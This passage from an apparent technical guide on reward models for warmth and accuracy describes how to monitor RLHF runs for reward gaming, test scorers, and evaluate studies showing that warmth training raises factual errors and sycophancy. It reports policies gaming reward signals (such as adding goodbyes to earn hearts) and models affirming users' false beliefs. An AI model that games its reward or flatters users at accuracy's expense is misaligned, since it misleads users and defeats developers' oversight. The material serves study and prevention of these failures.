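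During training, she should have every saved version of the policy answer the same prompts and count the same features in the answers. With only about 1,300 answers from each model, she would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in "bye" from 0.72 to 2.0 per cent, whereas Meta needed about a million prompts per policy to measure the change in hearts. She should count separately for different kinds of prompt, because a habit that appears mostly in emotional conversations may barely change the overall average.

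Comparing the frequency of every word with the starting model's, and investigating the largest changes, is safer than relying on a list of suspicious phrases prepared in advance. Few people would have thought to include "goblin" on such a list. Some words will change by chance, so each one needs checking on a fresh sample. Length is also worth tracking, since every answer late in ordinary training reached the length limit in Yang and colleagues' science experiment. But it can't replace the other counts, because in Meta's test average length changed by no more than 2 per cent while use of "bye" nearly quadrupled.

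An LLM agent can do some of this reading. Wang and colleagues gave one the training logs without telling it what flaw they had added. Its estimates of when the gaming began were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that read each step's outputs separately missed three of the six cases. The agent did better because it compared early answers with late ones. But each run had only one added flaw, and a real run may have several.

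The next check is a gold judge that has no part in training. It should come from a different model family than the training judge, because related models may share the same flaws. Yang and colleagues could afford to run theirs every 20 steps, even though it cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. They looked at the direction of the scores and ignored the size of the gap between the judges. A gold judge that is always too harsh lowers all its scores equally, but this can't make them fall over time while the training judge's scores rise.

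The gold judge should also compare whole answers without seeing the trait definitions, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that the rubric could hide the damage. Some prompts should contain a user's mistake, to reveal sycophancy. Human readers should also judge a sample, particularly for warmth, because an LLM judge may give high scores to the same phrases that the policy has learned to repeat. Average scores can hide answers that improved on some traits but not others, so it helps to report the share that improved on every trait. In Ba and colleagues' image experiments, their own method improved only 17 per cent of images on all four rewards.

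If a gold judge is too expensive, the policy's own probabilities may give a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues let the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely those same answers were without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around when the frontier models' scores peaked, while the training score gave no warning. The method needs a written rubric and has had few tests, so it is better as an extra signal than as a replacement for reading the answers.

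A weight sweep shows how much other traits decline each time the developer raises one trait's weight. Including a weight of zero lets the developer separate the effects of the trait from those of training in general. In Meta's results, the first increase in weight gained about 14 hearts per million for each 0.01 points of helpfulness lost, and the second gained about 10. Han and colleagues found such sweeps effective for limiting the problem, but each policy took one to two days on 256 high-end processors. A developer with a smaller budget could begin with a small model, then repeat the most promising weights at full size.

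She should write the stopping rule before the run begins, because rising scores and happy test users make it tempting to continue. A sensible rule might stop the run when the gold score stays below its best value for three checks in a row while the training score rises. It might also stop the run when a phrase or habit has become twice as common as in the starting model and readers find it out of place, as happened with "bye" in both of Meta's policies. In either case, she returns to the saved version with the best gold score and confirms its quality on new prompts, since the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

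The rule should also let people stop a release even when the metrics are good. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is qualitative and user tests are positive.

Stopping a run doesn't remove the habit from answers the policy has already written. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins. In its instructions for the coding tool Codex, OpenAI had to tell the model to leave them out.

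## Testing whether the scores hold on new prompts

Meta's P[Love] scores correlated at 0.95 with live reactions before Meta trained a policy to earn hearts, but the policy still learned to say goodbye to raise its score. A developer therefore needs to check whether the scorer ranks new answers correctly, whether it still does so when a policy trains against it, and whether the policy improves on tasks that the raters never judged.

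### Ranking new answers

The usual test is accuracy on ranked pairs of answers, as in RewardBench. The result can depend on details unrelated to their quality, such as the prompt format. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that five reward models got between 42 and 59 per cent of a set of test items right in one prompt format, and between 69 and 79 per cent in another. The first format was not much like the conversations used to train reward models. A developer should put new prompts in the scorer's usual format before concluding that it can't score them accurately.

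New prompts may also call for a different style of answer, and whether an answer is kind depends on the prompt too. In *RMGAP* (2026), each test item has four answers in different styles, a prompt to suit each style, and three wordings of every prompt. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, while a casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Four scorers with 8 billion parameters averaged between 65 and 70 per cent on the test.

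High accuracy on such tests doesn't guarantee good training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the scorer rates only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, and these prompts and answers may differ greatly from a benchmark's. *R-Align* (2026) compared two LLM judges with similar accuracy on three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by training the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, the other policy's performance collapsed. Malik and colleagues likewise conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for this kind of training but not sufficient.

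### Ratings and comparisons in one network

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested whether attribute ratings make a scorer harder to game on out-of-distribution prompts, which here means prompts from a different source than the scorer's training data. Their method, SMORM, adds two linear layers, or heads, to one language model. The comparison head gives a single score r, and the rating head gives a score s for each of HelpSteer2's five attributes. Training minimises the sum of the two losses described earlier:

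$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)+\sum_k\big(s_k-a_k\big)^2$$

The two terms can use different prompts and answers. The heads have separate weights and affect each other only through the shared network, which has to keep information about correctness, coherence and the other rated traits to predict the ratings.

For the out-of-distribution test, the comparisons came from Skywork80K, a set of about 80,000 pairs. The ratings came from HelpSteer2, but only for examples also in Skywork80K, so they added labels but no new text. The scorers and the policy all started from Gemma 2B, which has 2 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues took the prompts for optimisation from another collection, Unified-Feedback, using 20,000 examples for PPO and holding back 1,000 for evaluation. The gold judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

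The test was demanding because PPO ran with no KL penalty. For best-of-n, the researchers raised n from 1 to 405, where the KL divergence is about 5. They compared SMORM with a plain Bradley-Terry scorer and three other methods. ODIN trains separate scores for quality and length, and GRM trains the scorer to generate text as well as score it. The third method trains a comparison scorer and a rating scorer separately, then combines their scores.

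| Scorer | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| Separate comparison and rating scorers | Rose steadily | Rose, but stayed below the plain scorer |
| SMORM | Rose the most | Rose the most |

Adding attribute scores helped, since even the separately trained pair beat ODIN and GRM in both tests. But that pair did worse under best-of-n than the plain scorer, which had no attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak rating scorer for lowering the combined score.

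Another of their experiments used pairs of answers written in the same style, where one answer gets an important piece of information wrong. A scorer trained only on HelpSteer2 ratings gave the right and wrong answers the same correctness score on average. Its complexity scores should have matched within each pair, but the differences had a variance of 1.29. A jointly trained scorer, which also learned from 40,000 comparisons, scored the right answer 0.43 higher on correctness and reduced the variance for complexity to 0.11. Training on the comparisons had made the rating head respond more to substance and less to style.

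Zhang and colleagues used SMORM's rating head to score the policies' answers during PPO. When the policy trained against the plain scorer, its ratings for complexity and verbosity rose, while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When it trained against SMORM's comparison head, all five ratings rose. The second result is weaker evidence, because the rating head shares a network with the comparison head, whose score the policy was trained to raise.

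The size of SMORM's advantage on new prompts is also uncertain. With scorers built on Mistral 7B, a larger model, neither the plain scorer nor GRM was clearly gamed, although SMORM still did better. The gold judge was also a Mistral model, so it may have shared some of the scorers' errors. GPT-4o, a judge from another family, preferred SMORM's policy in 75.7 per cent of comparisons and the plain scorer's in 23.8 per cent. However, those scorers were trained on Unified-Feedback comparisons, so the prompts were not from a new source. None of the experiments tested warmth or kindness.

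### What SMORM's theorem guarantees

Policies trained on SMORM's comparison score alone did about as well as those trained on an average of both heads. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. If s̄ is the average of the K attribute scores, then

$$\bar s(x,y)\;\ge\;c\,r(x,y)-\varepsilon,\qquad c=\frac{\sum_k\alpha_k}{K\,\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$$

A high comparison score therefore guarantees a minimum average attribute score. μ is the average difference between the network's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers, and Σ measures how those differences vary. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of c depends on the α terms. Each α is, in effect, how much higher the rating head scores chosen answers than rejected ones on that attribute, on average.

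The key assumption is that these terms don't add up to a negative number, which means the attribute scores as a group must tend to rise with overall preference. This is reasonable for HelpSteer2's attributes, because people usually choose answers that are more helpful, correct and coherent.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee can be loose. Suppose c is 0.2, ε is 1, and an attribute score of zero is average. The theorem then guarantees that an answer with a comparison score of 3 has an attribute average of at least −0.4, which is below average. For an answer with a comparison score of 1, the guaranteed minimum is −0.8, but its actual attribute average could easily be higher than the first answer's. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate c or ε. The theorem also concerns the scores that the rating head predicts, and it does not show that those predictions are accurate.

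The theorem covers only the average, which is the larger problem for a character trait. Suppose a developer adds kindness as a sixth trait, and the α terms are 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.6 for correctness, 0.3 for coherence, 0.1 each for complexity and verbosity, and −0.3 for kindness. They add up to 1.4, so the assumption holds. But chosen answers are less kind than rejected ones, so a policy that raises the comparison score could become less kind without violating the guarantee.

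Negative or near-zero values for kindness are plausible, since the HelpSteer2 raters rarely mentioned friendliness or empathy when explaining their choices. When a user is mistaken, as the gambler is, a careful rater may reject the answer that sounds kindest. In conversations about grief, raters may usually prefer the kinder answer. A developer can check this by running the kindness head on the comparison data and averaging the gaps separately for each type of prompt.

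Joint training could still help a trait like this. In a second theorem, Zhang and colleagues argue that, with enough data, training both heads together reduces the errors of each, because every kind of label adds information about the shared network. They again assume a positive correlation, but the term for the added information is squared, so a trait that is negatively correlated with overall preference would add information too. Kindness ratings might therefore improve the scorer's accuracy even if a high comparison score guarantees nothing about kindness.

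### Tasks that the ratings never covered

A policy can earn higher scores on the training prompts while getting worse at something else. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, and its TruthfulQA score fell even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward and the run was short, with at most 64 steps of 128 answers.

| Policy | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | Arena Hard |
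|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6025 | 7.96 | 39.6 |
| PPO on HelpSteer2 prompts | 0.5629 | 8.13 | 39.9 |
| Direct preference optimisation on HelpSteer2 pairs | 0.6321 | 8.04 | 41.8 |
| The same, followed by pairs that the scorer ranked | 0.6328 | 8.09 | 42.5 |

The same policy improved slightly on MT-Bench and Arena Hard, which resemble ordinary user requests. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work also found that TruthfulQA scores dropped severely after PPO.

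The other rows of the table suggest that their explanation, a shortage of multiple-choice questions in the training prompts, is incomplete. Direct preference optimisation on the same dataset raised the TruthfulQA score. The scorer alone doesn't explain the drop either, because the policy in the last row also trained on the scorer's rankings and its score didn't fall. PPO itself probably contributed, perhaps through the errors in its learned expectations that the same research group later blamed for poor results on Arena Hard.

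Two further experiments could narrow down the cause of the drop. Researchers could add multiple-choice questions to the PPO prompts and check whether the drop disappears. They could also ask the TruthfulQA questions in open form and have people check the answers. If those answers were as truthful as before PPO, the training would have damaged the policy's ability to answer multiple-choice questions rather than its tendency to tell the truth.

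### What reward models memorise

A scorer can do well on familiar data because it has memorised particular examples or learned quirks of the dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation by training the same Bradley-Terry scorer 25 times on different parts of a dataset. Each pair of answers was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of the other five. If the scorers trained on a pair gave the preferred answer an average 0.95 probability of winning, and the others gave it 0.40, the difference of 0.55 would measure how much the scorers had memorised that pair.

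Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs of answers) and Community (about 137,000). The scorers memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one answer, although the researchers had expected a good scorer to learn general rules for these easy pairs and memorise the difficult exceptions. They suggest this happens because widening the gap between the two scores on an easy pair is a safe way to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss. Rating regression might have less of this problem because it penalises scores that overshoot the rating, but the study did not test it.

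The scorers also learned patterns that came from how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models, and the scorers learned to recognise the styles of the models that people usually preferred. They did much worse on new pairs in which a less popular model had written the better answer. In Community, they did poorly on new pairs from a group of less educated participants, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

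The scorers applied simple cues such as length and compliance too widely. On new pairs, they tended to favour longer answers and those that did what the user asked. They misjudged many exceptions, such as cases where people preferred a refusal or a one-word answer, until they were trained on them. Signs of sycophancy explained little of the scorers' behaviour.

These findings are associations and don't prove what caused any particular score. The scorers had only 1 billion parameters and trained for three passes over the data, although one pass gave the best results on held-out data. A smaller experiment using scorers with 3 billion parameters produced similar patterns.

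Trait scorers could learn the same kinds of shortcut. Because the two HelpSteer2 answers to a prompt came from different sources, a correctness head could learn to recognise a stronger model's style. If one model wrote most of the kind answers in a dataset, a kindness head could reward phrases that model often uses. A random test split wouldn't reveal this, because the same sources appear in both the training and test sets. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out whole groups, such as all the answers from one model or all the choices from one group of users.

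### A four-answer test

Held-out data can show that a score is wrong, but not whether it responded to the wrong trait. To check this, a developer can write four answers to each prompt: accurate and warm, accurate and blunt, inaccurate and warm, and inaccurate and blunt. Each score should change only when the trait it measures changes.

For the gambler, the accurate answers would say that red isn't due, and the inaccurate ones would say that it is. Both warm answers would contain the same sentence about how frightening it is to lose the rent. Across the set, though, the errors and the expressions of warmth should vary, or the test will measure how one phrase affects the scores.

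*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) used a similar design for a different kind of reward. The researchers took 100 correct answers in each of several areas, including arithmetic and programming. They made a wrong version of each with a minimal edit, then added a short harmless prefix to both. The errors lowered the reward more than the prefix changed it, and the correct version scored higher in at least 91.5 per cent of comparisons in every area. However, the prefix was a single fixed line, a much weaker change of style than making an answer warm.

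The edits have to change one trait at a time. The rewriting rules in *RewardExplainer* (2026) are a useful guide because they preserve unrelated content, the writing style and even existing errors. The study also adds a behaviour to one answer and removes it from another. A developer can do the same by making blunt answers warmer for half the prompts and removing the warmth from warm answers for the rest. The four answers should also have similar lengths and formatting, since *DynaCF* (2026) lists length and formatting among the common shortcuts, along with confident wording and stock phrases.

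*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes two checks for traces left by the writing process. The first is to train a simple classifier on style alone. If it can tell the accurate answers from the inaccurate ones, the scorer might be relying on style too. The second is to reword every answer and score it again to see whether the preferences stay the same.

Suppose the average scores over 200 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 4, are as follows. The numbers are invented.

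| Answer | Accuracy score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, warm | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Accurate, blunt | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Inaccurate, warm | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Inaccurate, blunt | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The warmth score works well. It is 2.0 points higher for warm answers than for blunt ones, and only 0.2 points higher for accurate answers than for inaccurate ones. The problem with the accuracy score is that it also rises with warmth. Accuracy raises it by an average of 1.8 points (1.6 for warm answers and 2.0 for blunt ones), and warmth raises it by an average of 0.6 (0.4 for accurate answers and 0.8 for inaccurate ones). Warmth therefore has a third as much effect on this score as accuracy does, and its effect is twice as large for inaccurate answers as for accurate ones.

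This changes the balance the developer chose. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, making an answer warm should add 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 to its reward. But it also raises the accuracy score, which adds another 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, for a total of 1.02. The blunt, accurate answer still scores higher than the warm, inaccurate one, by 2.60 to 2.30. If warmth didn't affect the accuracy scores of false answers, the blunt answer's lead would be larger, at 2.60 to 1.74.

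Averages can hide failures on individual prompts, so the developer should also count how often the warm, inaccurate answer gets the higher accuracy score. She should then show the same four answers to raters. If their accuracy ratings also rise with warmth, the scorer has probably learned a halo effect from its data, and she needs to change how she collects ratings. If the raters' scores don't rise with warmth, the fault probably arose in training.

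The P[Love] score did not respond to accuracy, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone. A warmth score should not respond to accuracy, but the same property would be a serious fault in a score for overall quality.

### Repeating the test with distressed users

A scorer that passes on neutral prompts may fail when the user is upset. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that emotional context can change how well language models handle facts, and a scorer built from a language model may have the same weakness. To check, the developer can score the same four answers after two versions of each prompt. For example, a student could ask whether red is due after eight blacks at roulette in one version, and a user who has lost his rent money and feels sick could ask the same question in the other.

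The warmth scores may reasonably differ, since a blunt reply is harsher to someone in distress. The accuracy scores should stay the same because the claims are the same. Suppose they change like this:

| Answer | Accuracy score, neutral user | Accuracy score, distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, warm | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Accurate, blunt | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, warm | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, blunt | 1.2 | 1.0 |

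For distressed users, accuracy and warmth each raise the accuracy score by an average of 1.3 points, so the score no longer separates the two traits. The blunt truth and the comforting falsehood both get an accuracy score of 2.6. Even if the warmth scores stay as they were, the comforting falsehood now has a higher reward than the blunt truth (2.72 vs. 2.18). The warm, accurate answer still has the highest reward, but that doesn't help if the policy rarely writes one.

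The developer should repeat both versions of the test during training, using the current policy's answers as the starting text. By then, the policy may express warmth in ways the original set did not include, and these may also affect the accuracy score.

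## What training for warmth does to accuracy and candour

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer, and all five then made more factual errors. They used supervised fine-tuning only to teach the models to imitate friendlier versions of ordinary answers, not to flatter or agree. The experiment shows that training for one trait can affect another even without a reward model.

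### The Oxford experiment

The Oxford Internet Institute team took 1,617 ShareGPT conversations, spread evenly over kinds of request such as factual, creative and technical. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers as if the user's closest friend were speaking. They told it to validate the user's feelings, say "we" and offer reassurance, but leave every fact unchanged. After checking 50 of the rewrites against the originals, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) and GPT-4o on the rewrites.

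They tracked warmth with SocioT Warmth, an automatic measure that compares the probability GPT-2 assigns to a text after words such as "My friend said" with the probability it assigns after words such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model as it stood after the second pass. People also rated the new answers as warmer.

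The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative), and 125 questions about conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers leniently, accepting an answer if any part of it matched the correct one.

Before the warmth training, the models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the question set. The training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for the model and the question set. In an example from Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), the original model replied that the Moon landings were real, while the warm model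 replied that there were many differing opinions about them.

The team also expanded the questions with sentences about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or what was at stake. Half of the conditions also included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

| What the message contains | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
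| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

### How the figures fit together

The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points, without explaining how it relates to the average of 7.43. The detailed tables in the preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), suggest an explanation. They give the gap between the warm and original versions of each model in 18 conditions, averaged over the question sets. The smallest gap is 0.25 points, for Llama 8B on plain questions, and the largest is 27.5, for Qwen when a sad user states a false belief. Only about a third of the gaps exceed 10 points, and nearly all of those belong to Qwen and Mistral, so the abstract's range describes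 these two worst-affected models better than the typical effect. GPT-4o, originally the most accurate of the five, mostly lost 2 to 8 points.

The press release also changes the unit from percentage points to per cent, reporting "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model gets 20 per cent of answers wrong, 10 per cent more mistakes would raise its error rate to 22 per cent, while an increase of 10 percentage points would raise it to 30 per cent.

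The effect of sadness also varies between models. For Qwen and the two Llamas, the gap was wider on sad messages without a false belief (11 to 21 points) than on plain questions (0 to 10 points). Sadness narrowed the gap for GPT-4o, from 4.1 to 2.3 points, and for Mistral, from 15.1 to 9.2. A developer therefore can't assume her model will be weakest with sad users.

Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap for false beliefs. According to the preprint, the warm models' error rate was already 7.6 points higher on messages without a false belief, averaged over all the kinds of message, so stating a false belief added about 3.4 points to the gap.

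### The controls

Fine-tuning can harm a model for reasons unrelated to tone, such as a general loss of ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models' errors appeared when they answered a user conversationally, so a developer who ran only the standard benchmarks would have missed the problem.

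Weaker safety training doesn't explain the errors either, since the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. But the warm Llamas declined far fewer medical questions. Of about 14,000 medical prompts, Llama 70B declined 633 before the training and 50 after, and Llama 8B declined 708 before and 56 after. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates, so the warm Llamas' rates include some questions that the originals had declined. Getting all of those questions wrong would add about four percentage points to the Llamas' medical gaps. The other three models had no such drop in refusals, so this can't explain the overall result.

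The warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o with cold rewrites, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were lower than the warm models' in every condition. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy. But the cold rewrites may differ from the warm ones in more than warmth, as the team acknowledges. The instructions for the cold rewrites also specified clarity and efficiency, which could improve accuracy by itself. In the preprint, cold training made Llama 70B between 4 and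 8 points more accurate. Training on the original answers would have been a more neutral comparison.

Finally, the team asked the original models for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. This had a weaker and less consistent effect than training. In the preprint, Qwen lost accuracy in all 18 conditions, by 2 to 12 points, while Llama 70B became more accurate in 15 of them. Llama lost accuracy only when a user stated a false belief and was also angry, sad or facing high stakes.

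### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment trained models to be warmer, which is like using a reward that gives weight to warmth and none to accuracy. The rewritten answers were meant to be accurate, but fine-tuning only taught the models to imitate them. No part of the training scored the models' own answers and made false ones less likely. The experiment therefore can't show what a reward with a substantial weight on accuracy would do.

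Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, optimising for warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. They acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that users may rarely express feelings while asking a factual question. Their estimate of the effect could be too low for other products, because a companion app might train on far more intimate conversations than they did. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

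### Warmth or fine-tuning?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* provides the neutral control. A team from INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, and the University of British Columbia rebuilt the Oxford dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter models. One version of the data kept the original answers and another used warm rewrites. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost. MASK measures honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when not under pressure.

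| Test | Llama 3.1, original answers | Llama 3.1, warm | Qwen3, original answers | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, original answers | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

Training on the original answers did about as much harm as training on the warm ones, and for DeepSeek-R1 it did more. The INSAIT team attribute the harm to the mismatch between long conversations in the training data and short factual questions in the tests. This seriously challenges the Oxford result, at least for small models. Llama 8B was the only model in the Oxford study that clearly lost general knowledge, and the Oxford team ran the cold control only on larger models.

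Even so, a mismatch in the data can't easily explain the cold control, in which models trained on the same conversations kept their accuracy. The reply's main text does not discuss this control. The INSAIT team tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions. That format may hide the damage, since most of Oxford's warm models did well on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice. They also trained on about ten times as many conversations at twice the learning rate, which probably causes more general damage regardless of tone.

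The team next measured accuracy and candour separately. They took 4,803 prompts, mostly from training sets related to the tests, and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers. One set was warm throughout. In the other, the tone suited the task, for example direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users and warm for emotional support. After training on the warm set, the models' scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA stayed within 3 points of their starting values. But honesty on MASK fell from 50 to 27 per cent for Llama, from 31 to 22 for Qwen and from 68 to 55 for DeepSeek. After training on the varied set, they scored 42, 51 and 62. MASK has only 125 items, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, both sets used the same prompts, and the result suggests that a model trained to be warm about everything can become less candid with little change in its factual accuracy.

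Prompts showed a similar pattern in Llama, whose honesty and accuracy scores fell with a large increase in warmth but not with a small one. A prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second raised honesty on MASK from 50 to 85 per cent and TruthfulQA from 74 to 80, while empathy rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5. Oxford's prompt, which asks for warmth everywhere, raised empathy to 4.7 but lowered MASK to 38 per cent and TruthfulQA to 58. In GPT-4o-mini, however, even Oxford's prompt raised honesty, from 12 to 44 per cent.

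Only one of the team's experiments used a reward. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by PERM's method. The reward added a rating of general quality, scaled by 0.5, to the combined empathy score. Accuracy was one of the rating's five criteria, and the only penalty was for long answers. Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. TriviaQA fell from 35 to 29 per cent and MASK from 26 to 20, while TruthfulQA stayed the same and MedQA rose by 2 points. The judge had no reference answers, so it could not reliably catch false claims. The evidence is weak, because it comes from a single run and 6 points on MASK is only seven or eight items, but it suggests that a small accuracy term scored without reference answers does little to prevent such losses. The team leaves a reward that scores both empathy and correctness to future work.

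### Traits as directions inside a model

One explanation for such side effects is that a model represents the two traits in overlapping ways. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. Directions for character traits are known as persona vectors. To find one for warmth, a researcher can average the activations for warm texts and subtract the average for neutral ones. Adding some of this vector v to an activation h while the model writes makes the output warmer:

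$$h' = h + c\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The number c sets the strength of the step. If another trait's direction is at an angle θ to v, the same step moves the activation by c × cos θ along that direction. At 90 degrees the other trait doesn't change, but at 60 degrees it moves half as far as warmth does.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors with prompting and fine-tuning in four models. Vectors gave finer control over the strength of an emotion, but strong settings made the text less coherent. In Llama 3.1 8B, one strong setting conveyed the intended emotion in 92 per cent of open-ended answers but reduced coherence from 4.7 to 1.7 out of 5. Prompts with examples achieved 87 per cent with a coherence of 4.3. The side effects of steering were hard to predict. Steering towards joy could make a model less resistant to false information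 and less careful about privacy, while steering towards anger made it more toxic but less likely to leak information.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to warmth and compliance with harmful requests. If the directions for these two traits are close together, training a model for warmth should also make it more compliant. The directions were well aligned in Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning but only weakly aligned in the Mistral and Qwen models. One form of fine-tuning in the study improved safety while raising warmth above its starting level in every model, which is evidence against a fixed link between warmth and compliance. The result is weaker evidence about factual accuracy, since Oxford's warm models became less accurate without complying with more harmful requests.

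Character training would be a good setting for testing several traits together because it shapes a model's manner as a whole. *Open character training*, by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), describes an open method for shaping an assistant's persona through constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training. A developer could include both warmth and honest correction in the principles, then run Oxford's tests on the resulting model.

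### Is the conflict inherent?

The conflict between warmth and accuracy may come from the training data. People who want to stay close to someone often soften hard truths or tell white lies, so the text that models learn from may contain many warm evasions and few warm corrections. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause, along with human raters who prefer a warm answer to a correct one. If the data is the cause, better examples could reduce the conflict. The results from varying the tone support this view, as do the differences between models. After training on the same warm rewrites, Llama 8B did almost no worse on plain questions, while Mistral did 15 points worse.

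The conflict may be inherent, because seeming warm partly involves validating a person's feelings, which Oxford's instructions for the rewrites called for. A reply can validate a feeling without validating the belief behind it, but a gambler who is certain that red is due may still find even the gentlest correction colder than agreement. If so, a scorer that predicts his reaction perfectly will reward agreement.

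The answer therefore depends on who judges the warmth. An outside reader could give full marks for both traits to the reply that comforts and corrects the gambler, so much of the damage in these experiments looks avoidable. But if the warmth score comes from the user's reaction, better training data won't completely remove the conflict, because some users prefer to hear that they are right.

### Users' ratings of supportive advice

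*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of a study later published in *Science*, measured this preference in advice about personal conflicts. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which the community had voted that they had. On average, eleven leading models told the posters they were not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

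They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed them or did not. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated its responses 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The first experiment found larger effects on people's judgement of the conflict and the same 9 per cent difference in rated quality.

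The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, and this did not change the effects. People were therefore responding to the agreement itself, not only to a friendly tone.

Participants rated quality, but ratings of supportiveness would probably show at least as large an effect, because a user who is told he did nothing wrong is likely to feel supported. The friend who never gets an apology doesn't rate the answer. Meta's hearts and OpenAI's thumbs ratings carry the same risk.

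Training can magnify even a 9 per cent preference. In the live experiment, the difference in quality was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.077 on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a scorer learns exactly this preference, and an affirming reply and a candid one start out equally likely. Under the exact solution to the training problem, the affirming reply becomes about twice as likely as the candid one if β is 0.1, and about 2,100 times as likely if β is 0.01. Giving the score a trait weight of 0.3 reduces the second figure to about ten.

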